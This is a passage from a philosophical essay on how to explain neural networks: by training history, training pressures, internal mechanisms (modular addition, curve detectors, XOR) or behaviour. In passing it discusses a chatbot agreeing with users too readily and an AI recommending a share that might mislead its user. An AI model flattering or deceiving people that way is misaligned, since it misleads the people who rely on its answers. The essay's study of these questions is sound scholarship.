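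Finding a single solution in nature also doesn't prove that the task required it. A species may solve a problem in one way because its ancestors happened upon that way and their descendants were stuck with it. Cao and Yamins go too far when they say that such a case has no "why" because the outcome was an accident of history. The history explains the outcome even though the task doesn't, and someone who shares Saphra's view would say that this is exactly when we need the history. With networks, we can find out whether the task required a solution or the solution was an accident by training more of them under the same constraints, which biologists can seldom do with evolution.

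Some researchers also question the resemblance between networks and brains. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, cite a study by Sexton and Love in which activity from early visual areas reproduced a network's performance only when connected to one of the network's high layers. This is a problem for the view that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas. Colaço and colleagues think the question of whether networks explain vision is badly posed until someone says which aspect of vision they want to explain and which features of the network they attribute to the brain. They don't conclude that networks fail to explain vision.

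### Asking why brains are as they are

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, turn this kind of reasoning into a research method. They suggest training networks on various tasks and seeing which networks develop a given peculiarity of human perception. If only the networks trained on a certain task develop it, the peculiarity may be a consequence of being good at that task.

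Dobs and colleagues applied this approach to faces. People recognise faces much less well upside down, and the loss is greater than for other objects. Psychologists had long taken this as a sign that the brain treats faces in a special way. Networks trained to identify faces showed the same effect, but networks trained to recognise objects did not, even when their training included just as many faces. A network trained to tell cars apart was worse at upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones.

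This argument works even if the face task has several solutions, as long as most of them share the peculiarity. It assumes that the researchers tried the relevant tasks and that brains respond to the same pressures as networks. The experiments show that learning to identify upright faces is enough to produce the effect, but the human effect could have a different origin, because evolution could have built in a mechanism with the same weakness.

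### Errors that next-word training predicts

McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), apply similar reasoning to language models. They start from the problem a model has to solve, which they divide into the training task, the distribution of the training text and the architecture. Because next-word prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to the kind of text that people often write, McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where the answer's probability should not matter.

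One of these tasks is decoding a shift cipher. In the version called rot-13, the writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so "cat" becomes "png". Decoding follows the same mechanical procedure whether the sentence is ordinary or strange. Yet GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a high-probability sentence and only 13% when it was a low-probability one. It was also much worse at rarer shifts than at rot-13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers.

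Bayes' theorem suggests why. A model that decodes imperfectly has to combine the evidence in the message with how probable each sentence was beforehand. Suppose the letters favour the correct sentence over a more ordinary rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 100 times as common. The rival is then five times as probable. If the model decoded perfectly, the evidence would be overwhelming and the prior probabilities would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues add that seeing language models as next-word predictors makes them more impressive in one respect, since it is remarkable that such a system can do rot-13 at all.

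The argument assumes that nearly every way of predicting text well includes a preference for common text, and that models carry this preference over to tasks where it does harm. It doesn't require all language models to share a mechanism. The first assumption is hard to doubt. The cipher experiments support the second, but only indirectly, because McCoy and colleagues varied the messages and not the training. A person decoding by hand might also be tempted by the more ordinary word. A more direct test would be to train a model on text in which a shift of 2 is common and rot-13 is rare, and see whether it became better at the shift of 2.

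In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiments with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It improved most on the rare versions of common tasks, and it used less reasoning when the answer was probable.

These models are now old, and their scores don't tell us how well a 2026 model decodes ciphers. A good enough model would decode every message, leaving no gap in accuracy. This wouldn't refute the account, which is about where errors occur when there are any, and researchers might still look for a difference in how much reasoning the model needs. But the account could be made to fit either result if its defenders attribute a lasting gap to next-word training and the lack of one to later training. To avoid this, they have to say in advance how much of the gap a given amount of later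 training should remove.

### What a part is for

Explanations by training pressure often contain the word "for". A researcher who says that a neuron is for detecting edges usually means that detecting edges is the reason the network has it. Philosophers of biology have a theory of this usage, the selected effects theory, which holds that a part's function is whichever of its effects led natural selection, or some similar process, to favour it.

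Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, explains the theory's appeal. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function, because holding up glasses had nothing to do with why people have noses. When biologists say that a zebra's stripes are for deterring biting flies, they are explaining why zebras have stripes. An effect of stripes can explain the stripes because earlier stripes deterred flies and so led to later ones. Because a function depends on history, a broken arm can still have a function that it can't perform.

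Under the traditional theory, only things that reproduce or are copied have functions, which excludes most of what changes in a brain during its lifetime. Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't have offspring, but some last while others disappear. Garson therefore extends the theory so that a part's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than others in the same population.

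Experiments on kittens illustrate Garson's theory. If a newborn kitten has one eye covered for a few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the cover comes off. Disuse can't be the whole reason, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps neurons that respond to both. The synapses that carry signals from the open eye must be displacing the others. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information because that is why they survived.

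The theory requires this competition. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson says that if no other connection loses as a result, there has been no selection and the connection gains no new function.

Without such a restriction, the theory would imply that rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson replied that rocks don't form a population, because the survival of one doesn't affect the others. The philosopher Karen Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind one another down. Garson answered that in a real population most members affect most others, whereas in a pyramid of ten rocks only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch. Critics responded with the example of rocks in a tumbler, where they all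 collide with one another.

In 2024 Garson revised the definition to require that the members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using a common resource, as animals do at a water hole. This excludes the rocks, but *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the condition about types fails. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends the older requirement of reproduction.

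### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think training is enough like natural selection to create functions. Configurations of weights that reduce the loss tend to last, as useful traits do, and a configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. They point out that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

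Garson's definition raises a different problem, because an ordinary training run has only one configuration at a time. Each step replaces it with a slightly different one, so there is no population in which one configuration could outlast another. If gradient descent selects anything, it must select among the parts of a single network.

Parts of a network can compete to reduce the same error. Suppose two parts contribute amounts a and b to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is (a + b − 1)². The slope of the loss is 2(a + b − 1) with respect to both a and b. If a reaches 1 while b is still close to 0, the slope is almost zero and training barely increases b. The remaining error is a shared resource, like the water in Garson's example, because any error one part removes is no longer there for the other to reduce. Weight decay then shrinks any part that doesn't lower the loss enough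 to offset the penalty on its size.

The adding network, for example, first memorised its training pairs, then developed rotations, and then lost the memorised answers, perhaps because rotations produce the same answers with smaller weights. The rotations outlasted the memorised answers because of what they did, and both depended on the same training error. This nearly satisfies Garson's definition, although it is debatable whether memorised answers and rotations are things of the same type.

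Where parts don't compete, gradient descent looks more like Hebb's rule, and a strengthened connection gains no new function under Garson's definition. This seems too strict. Hebb's rule strengthens a connection because two neurons were active together, whether or not this is useful, but gradient descent strengthens it because doing so would lower the loss. Under gradient descent, then, an effect of the connection explains its strength, which is the kind of explanation the theory was meant to capture. This still differs from the zebra's stripes, which spread because they had already deterred flies, whereas the optimiser calculates what a tiny change would do before making it.

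Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, fits Garson's theory better. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely. For similar reasons, Garson treats an animal's trial-and-error learning as a kind of selection. This doesn't settle whether such training also selects motives.

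On another account, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a thing can derive a function from whatever produced it, if producing such things is how the producer performs its own function. A training program's function is to make networks with a low loss, so perhaps the parts of those networks derive functions from it. But those functions would then come from the engineers' purposes. They would no longer depend on whether one part had outlasted another during training, and functions were explanatory because of that dependence.

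The theory does help with vestigial structures. Garson's 2024 account ties functions to recent selection, so a part can lose a function that it once had. The class-selective neurons that Ranadive and colleagues found in the earlier layers of image networks may have had a function during the first pass and none by the end. If they were only ever a by-product of something else, they never had one. Disabling them in the finished network can't tell us which. (Philosophers also disagree about whether selection explains the traits of any single animal, and about whether a randomly assembled copy of an animal would have functions at all.)

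### When "it was trained to" explains something

Critics complain that explaining a network's behaviour by what training rewarded is empty. Suppose someone says that a chatbot agrees with its users too readily because it was trained to. If the only evidence that training rewarded agreement is that the chatbot agrees with people, this just restates the behaviour. The same kind of explanation could be given for any behaviour, since someone could say that a quarrelsome chatbot was trained to quarrel.

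An explanation is better if we can identify the reward without looking at the finished chatbot. If people rated its answers during training, we can go back to the ratings and count how often they preferred the answer that agreed with the user. This tests the explanation, which is wrong if the raters had no such preference. We should also ask what else would have earned high ratings. If the raters scored polite corrections just as highly, their preferences don't explain why the chatbot agrees instead. If the explanation is right, training on ratings that favour polite correction should produce a chatbot that agrees less.

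The experiments on faces meet this standard. Dobs and colleagues chose the tasks themselves, compared networks trained on different ones and reversed the effect by turning the training pictures upside down. The cipher experiments only partly meet it. The claim about decoding errors is more than a restatement of the training objective, because predicting the next word doesn't specifically involve ciphers, but the claim hasn't been tested by training networks differently. The contravariance principle can't meet the standard by itself, because it is true however a network turns out. It helps to explain a network only when we have separate evidence that the task is hard and that its solutions resemble one another.

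## The view that the finished network holds the explanation

Once training has ended, a network's output depends only on its weights and the input. Someone who wants to know why it gave a certain answer can therefore study the finished network without knowing its training history. Some people conclude that the weights make this history redundant. Even someone who doesn't accept that conclusion can prefer to study the finished network, because it is still available when the checkpoints are lost and researchers can repeat any experiment on it exactly.

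People who take this approach disagree about whether to look for a mechanism inside the network or for regularities in what it does.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define what researchers who study mechanisms are looking for. They think that a network that works on new cases must have learned some of the structure in its data, and that its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its answers. The researcher's job is to extract that explanation. The extracted explanation must match the network step by step, giving intermediate values for each layer that are close to those the network computes, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. A pocket calculator programmed to add modulo 113 would give the same answers as the adding network, but a description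 of the calculator's program would not be a faithful explanation of the network.

They also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic. It must be model-level, meaning it is about the network itself and not the larger system around it. A chatbot, for instance, consists of a language model, a method for choosing words from the model's probabilities, and perhaps some tools. If the chatbot gets a long multiplication right by using a calculator, the explanation includes the calculator, so it is not model-level.

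An explanation must also be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

The causal-mechanistic condition requires a chain of causes with no gaps. The law that all metals expand when heated can explain why a heated metal rod gets longer, but it leaves out the steps in between. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and lengthens the rod. An explanation can be ontic without meeting this condition. For example, "the cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but doesn't describe a process.

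Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines as yielding testable predictions. The claim that the adding network relies on five frequencies predicts that removing one will make its answers worse, but the claim that it has grasped the idea of addition doesn't predict the effect of removing anything.

### Purposes and efficiency

These conditions exclude explanations by purpose. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives the heart's purpose but leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that move the blood. Someone who knew only that the adding network's rotations are there to keep the loss low could not work out how it gets 37 from 100 and 50. Adding a causal account of how weight decay favoured the rotations, as the selected effects theory does for the zebra's stripes, would place the causes in training, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi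 want an account of the mechanism in the finished model.

An explanation of grokking is harder to classify. Grokking occurs when a network masters its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Varma and colleagues explained it by the efficiency of circuits, which are groups of connected parts that do a job together. They argue that a circuit using a general method can give equally confident answers with smaller weights than a circuit that memorises, so weight decay comes to favour the general circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that this can be seen as a non-ontic explanation because efficiency is a hypothesised measure. Unlike neurons and weights, which are things in the network, efficiency is a quantity that researchers introduce to make the network's behaviour easier to understand and predict.

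This reason may not be good enough. The weights are real, and circuit efficiency summarises facts about them, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that features, the variables in a network's computation, are real, although nobody observes them directly either. They compare features to subatomic particles and defend their reality with the no-miracles argument, which holds that if a theory makes many accurate new predictions, it would be a miracle if the things it mentions didn't exist. The same argument would support the reality of circuit efficiency if that concept led to accurate new predictions.

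A better reason not to call this explanation mechanistic is that it leaves out how either circuit produces an answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't intend "mechanistic" as praise, and they expect some work that doesn't meet their conditions to be useful.

### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists divide a capacity into simpler ones, work out which parts of the organism are responsible for each, and interfere with those parts to check. Most work on explainable AI instead develops separate tools for separate purposes. One tool might highlight the part of a photograph that most affected a decision, and another might tell an applicant what to change to get a loan. Kästner and Crook think these tools are useful but don't reveal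 how the network works as a whole.

The main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues noticed that some of its neurons seemed to detect curves. They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, grouped the neurons in the first five layers by what these images showed, and traced the connections back to the input. Simple edge detectors fed neurons that responded to lines and rough curves, and those fed the curve detectors. This circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe it.

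Researchers can easily see what they expect in generated images, so the team also tested the neurons on natural photographs. The neurons might still have recognised only a few particular curved objects, so the team drew artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to them all. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand according to the description, and its responses were very similar to the original's. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, since a wrong description would probably have failed it. The test shows that a circuit of the kind described can respond to curves much as InceptionV1 does. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects curves in the same way, because two different designs could respond alike.

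Kästner and Crook also think that knowing the mechanism helps people anticipate failures. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why it matters so much. People could have discovered the problem without looking inside the model, by testing a labelled apple, but knowing about the neurons gives them a reason to try it.

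One objection is that large networks are too complicated to explain this way. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to examine each weight, because the same patterns recur. For example, many neurons in InceptionV1 detect the same shape at different angles, so one description covers them all. Another objection is that decades of neuroscience have not explained the brain. They reply that researchers have complete access to a network and can perform any experiment on it.

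They are less convincing on whether researchers can keep up with new models. They hope that discoveries about one network will apply to others, partly because Cao and Yamins argue that a hard task has few solutions. But as we saw, those few solutions could still differ greatly.

### How the adding network adds

The adding network has one of the most complete mechanistic explanations of any network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation meets their standard of faithfulness. The explanation is easiest to follow starting from a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. This is correct, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

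The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two angles x and y, it uses the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines of 270° and 150° are 0 and about −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities then give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which is the point at 60°. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The score is 1 for the number 2, about 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock.

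With 113 numbers, the network does this at five frequencies. At frequency k, the number n has an angle of nk/113 of a full turn. When k is 14, ignoring whole turns, 100 is at about 140.2° and 50 is at about 70.1°. These add up to 210.3°, the angle for 37. But 45 is at 207.1° and scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network separates 37 from 45 by adding up the scores from all five frequencies. If the five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4. No wrong answer can score 5, because every wrong answer has a different angle from 37 at every frequency.

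The first set of weights turns the two numbers into cosines and sines. The attention heads and hidden neurons then multiply these, and the last weights compare the result with the candidate answers. Nanda and colleagues first found evidence for this in the weights, where only six of 56 possible frequencies were substantially present and later parts of the network used only five of those. A simple formula with a single frequency also closely predicted how 433 of the 512 hidden neurons varied with the inputs.

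They then changed the finished network to see whether these patterns mattered. The account implies that the final scores depend on ten directions in the activity of the hidden neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. A direction here is a particular weighted combination of the neurons. The losses were as follows:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
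| 433 hidden neurons replaced by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Only the ten directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the five frequencies removed from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also did significant damage, while removing any other frequency did none. This is strong evidence because the researchers showed that the network depends on the parts in the explanation and on little else.

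The network improved when Nanda and colleagues deleted what they had not explained, apparently because the rest was just interference. Their explanation therefore describes a slightly better network than the real one. It accounts for about 95% of the variation in the scores, and anyone who wanted to know why the network is a little less confident about some pairs than others might have to study the remaining 5%.

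### When several mechanisms fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible subnetwork.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent ways to interpret what the neurons in each circuit were doing.

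Another strategy is to begin with a possible algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that the two aren't both true, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". To test for the first method, a researcher looks for neurons that seem to represent "both are true", then runs the network with only one input true but replaces the activity of those neurons with what it would be if both were true. If the network uses this method, its output should change from true to false. An algorithm passes perfectly if every such swap has the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

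XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. A harder task gives researchers more chances to tell two explanations apart, but a larger network also contains far more subnetworks, and nobody can check them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a real example in which two research teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right, although both had seemed valid.

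Part of the ambiguity may be real. If a network contains two circuits that can each do the job, a researcher who finds both has discovered that the network has a backup. But this doesn't help decide which of two incompatible algorithms a network uses when both fit it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might not need a unique explanation. An engineer may be satisfied with any account that predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. People who want to understand the network could adopt stricter tests or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Requiring such agreement resembles what Kästner and Crook admire in the work on curves.

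Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between rivals by comparing their virtues, such as simplicity and success with new data. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust them to fit whatever happens. They give a formula for this:

score = log(probability of the data according to the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve its score. If two explanations of the XOR network both predict its behaviour with certainty, the logarithm is 0 for each, so the simpler one scores higher. However, different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently. More than one explanation can also be hard to vary, since each only has to score at least as well as its close neighbours.

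Preferring simplicity can also mislead because gradient descent can leave vestigial structures behind, so the true mechanism may be more complicated than necessary. A researcher who always chose the simplest circuit would tend to miss these structures. The training history could help by showing which of two possible circuits formed first or whether one took over from the other.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

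In large language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activity of one layer using only a few of its own units at a time. They hope each of these units will represent one recognisable feature.

There are far too many units to inspect by hand, so a language model does it. The model reads passages that activate a unit and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages are the ones that activate the unit. If it usually judges correctly, the unit gets a high interpretability score.

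Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether networks have to be trained to get high automated interpretability scores. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In some copies they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They also used checkpoints from before training began. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these networks. In many cases, particularly in the larger models, the scores for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones.

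The scoring still has some meaning. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every word of the trained model's input with fresh random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. They suggest, as one possibility, that text already has a suitable structure. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve enough of the difference between words for the autoencoder to find a unit for "Tuesday" or "cat". Such a unit would be easy to interpret, but it would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

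They did find a difference in the kind of feature. In the later layers of the trained models, units responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random models, most units still responded to only one or a few. But variety alone is a poor measure of abstraction, because the units in the control also responded to many different words.

Heap and colleagues mention other studies with more encouraging results. Interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random networks when the networks had only one layer, and sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Their own result counts mainly against treating a good description of a unit as evidence that the network learned it or uses it. It doesn't undermine the explanation of the adding network, because Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies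 and measured how much worse the network performed.

Researchers still rely on such scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once, which should make them easier to interpret. Its neurons scored 0.866, where 0.5 is chance. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, and an ordinary model that predicted text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605. These comparisons suggest that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. A comparison with an untrained model of the same design would show how much of the 0.866 is due to training.

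An untrained network is the first checkpoint of a training history. So even researchers who care only about the finished network may need to look at an earlier checkpoint if they want to claim that training produced the features they found.

### Explaining a network by its behaviour

Behavioural explanations don't require access to the weights, so people can use them for commercial models whose weights are secret. They can also be more general than mechanistic ones. "It adds modulo 113" is true of all five adding networks, even though they have different frequencies. If two networks follow the same rule, someone who only wants to use them may not care how each one implements it.

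Many behavioural methods explain a single decision. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows roughly how much each part of the input mattered. According to Kästner and Crook, LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better.

Another method looks for the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Imagine that a bank's network has in effect learned this rule, with income in thousands of pounds:

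score = income − 10 × number of missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of £35,000 and two missed payments scores 15 and doesn't get the loan. The applicant would have got it with an income of £40,000, or with only one missed payment. This explanation passes Woodward's test, and it may be exactly what the applicant wants to know, especially if the bank reports changes that the applicant can make, unlike undoing a missed payment.

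These input counterfactuals aren't unique either. Which of the two changes is smaller depends on how we compare £5,000 with a missed payment. Each counterfactual also describes a single case, so the applicant can't use it to work out what the bank would decide about someone else, and we can't learn anything about training from it. The claim that the bank would have approved the same applicant if it had trained its network on different customers is a training counterfactual, which we couldn't confirm by experimenting with applications.

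### Beliefs and goals

People mostly explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can do the same with machines. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

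A chess program illustrates the advantage of the intentional stance. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, we can predict that the program will take it, because the program "wants" to win and "knows" that queens are valuable. We don't need to know its code. The same prediction would work for thousands of chess programs with very different insides. Dennett thought that anything we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs, but one can use the method without accepting that.

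John Zerilli, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, applies this idea to machine decisions. When a loan officer turns someone down, we ask for the officer's reasons and don't expect an account of what their neurons were doing. Zerilli argues that demanding a comparable account from a machine would be a double standard, since we would accept an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals from a person.

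We can often extend a person's reasons to new situations because people have similar minds and we have long experience of them. The comparison is weaker for a network, which may make the decisions we'd expect from a careful loan officer while responding to something no loan officer would consider. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a similar worry about an AI that recommends a share. Its record of good advice is some reason to trust it, but a poor one if it might be trying to mislead us this time.

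### When similar networks come apart

Two networks can behave identically on every test and still differ on untested inputs. A tester who used only the training pairs could not tell the finished adding network from the same network after 5,000 passes, when it still got most other pairs wrong. Saying that the earlier network "wants" to give the correct sum would also hide this difference.

The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose one chess program tries to win the game and another tries to capture as many pieces as it can. They'll often choose the same move, since capturing pieces usually helps a player win. They'll choose different moves when the best move is to sacrifice a queen for checkmate. If the test positions include no sacrifices, the results support both descriptions equally.

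A tester can't solve this by trying every input. Even a 10-by-10 picture with only black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a behavioural explanation has to leave out large parts of the input space or describe them only coarsely, so we shouldn't rely on it for unfamiliar inputs when a lot is at stake.

Mechanistic explanations still partly face this difficulty. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate how well an algorithm matches a network from a random sample of inputs, so they could miss a part that none of those inputs activates. But a mechanism can give us a reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. The account of rotations implies that the adding network will correctly add pairs nobody has tested, because the method works for any two numbers. With only a list of correct answers, we have to assume that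 the untested pairs are like the tested ones.

The following table compares both kinds of explanation with those based on a network's history and on the pressures of training.

| Kind | Question it answers | Evidence it needs | Changes it helps us predict | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | How did this network come to have this structure? | Checkpoints from its own run, and repeat runs with changes at particular stages | Changing a run partway through | Mistaking the order of events for cause and effect |
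| Pressure | Why do training runs like this tend to give this result? | Many runs with different seeds, data or objectives | Changing the data, objective or optimiser | Restating the behaviour as what training rewarded |
| Mechanistic | How does the finished network turn this input into this output? | Changes to internal parts, and comparisons with rival mechanisms and untrained networks | Removing or editing parts of the network | Accepting one mechanism when others fit equally well |
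| Behavioural | Which inputs lead to which outputs? | Tests on many inputs, including unusual ones | Changing the input | Extending a pattern to inputs where it no longer holds |

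## Whether history explains anything once the weights are known

The adding network would still output 37 for the inputs 100 and 50 if someone had typed in its weights by hand instead of training it. According to the redundancy argument, its training history therefore explains nothing about that output. The argument starts from a true claim about probability, but its conclusion also depends on a second, much less plausible claim.

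### The redundancy argument

Call the training history H, the weights W, the input X and the output Y. W includes the architecture, and X includes everything the network receives, such as any hidden instructions that a company adds to a user's message. Then

P(Y | W, X, H) = P(Y | W, X)

Once we know a network's weights and input, learning its training history doesn't change the probability of any output. In statistical terms, the output is conditionally independent of the history given the weights and the input. This holds even for a chatbot that picks its words at random from its probabilities, because the randomness in those picks doesn't depend on how it was trained.

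Training history can affect what the finished network does only by affecting its weights. If an early stage of training caused a model's odd behaviour, that stage must have left some trace in the weights. If two runs ended with exactly the same weights, the two networks would behave alike, however different the runs had been.

The output can still depend on the history. Suppose, for simplicity, that every run with weight decay learns rotations, that every run without it learns a lookup table, and that a lookup table gives a random answer to any pair it hasn't stored. If we know only whether a network's run used weight decay, the probability that it answers 37 to the unseen pair 100 and 50 is 1 with weight decay and 1/113, or about 0.9%, without it. Weight decay makes this difference by changing the network's final weights.

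The equation shows that history explains nothing only if we also assume that a cause no longer helps explain an outcome once we know a later state that determines it. This assumption rules out too much. Just before it answers, the adding network computes a list of numbers that its last set of weights turns into scores. Once we know those numbers and the last weights, we don't need the earlier weights or the inputs to work out the answer. The assumption would therefore imply that the inputs 100 and 50 don't help explain why the network outputs 37. People who study mechanisms can't accept that, so they can't use the assumption to dismiss history.

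Another problem with the argument is that having the weights is not the same as understanding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers, who have the weights but don't understand them, to a physicist who could see every subatomic particle and move each atom at will.

### A network that arose by chance

A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson seems to strengthen the redundancy argument. Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (2014) quotes the original 1987 passage. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless held that the replica can't recognise his friends, since "it never cognized anything in the first place", and that it means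 nothing by the sounds it makes.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the adding network, which is extremely improbable but possible. The resulting network would have the same rotations at the same five frequencies, and deleting the same ten directions would ruin its answers. Everything in the mechanistic explanation would be true of it. But the claim that it has rotations because weight decay favoured them would be false, since it was never trained.

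The chance network shows that a mechanism can work the same way whatever its origin, so someone who wants to know only how the network gets 37 from 100 and 50 can ignore the training. But training may still explain why the real network has rotations. Similarly, if a floor is wet from rain, the rain explains why it is wet, even if a burst pipe could have left it looking the same.

Davidson's own conclusion, which was about meaning and recognition, reveals an exception to the equation, because some descriptions of behaviour refer to the past. If a language model outputs a paragraph from a novel in its training data, we may say that it has reproduced its training data. A chance copy of the model would output the same paragraph without reproducing any training data, since it never had any. The weights and the input determine the probability of the words, but not whether the words came from the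 training data. A novelist who accuses a company of copying therefore needs the training history, however well the company's engineers understand the weights.

Philosophers disagree about how many other descriptions depend on the past in this way. On the selected effects theory, for example, the parts of the chance network would have no functions. Someone who finds that implausible could still accept the point about the novel.

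### Information about causes

The philosopher David Lewis replies directly to the redundancy argument in *Causal Explanation*. He argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash might be caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Those causes have their own causes, which are also causes of the crash. If one person says the cause was the tyre, another the drink, and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless, they may agree about the whole causal history and differ only about which part matters for their purposes.

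That history also includes the car's position and velocity a split second before the impact. These nearly determine whether there will be a crash, much as the weights and the input determine the network's output. But an inquest that reported only the position and velocity would leave out what most people wanted to know.

On Lewis's view, an output's causal history includes training and ends with the computation inside the network. Lewis counts lasting conditions, such as the presence of copper in a sample, as events that can have causes, so we can ask for the causal history of the rotations as well as of a single answer.

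Even explanations that sound empty can contain information. In an old joke, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis points out that this at least rules out a conspiracy in which the opium is inert and the merchants secretly give every patient a real sleeping drug. Likewise, "the chatbot agrees with people because it was trained to" rules out its agreeing only because of a hidden instruction in its input. Lewis also thinks that denying a cause can be an explanation. If a CIA man was present when a foreign leader dropped dead, it is informative to learn that his presence was a coincidence. Similarly, if two chatbots make the same strange mistake, it is informative to learn that neither was trained on the other's output.

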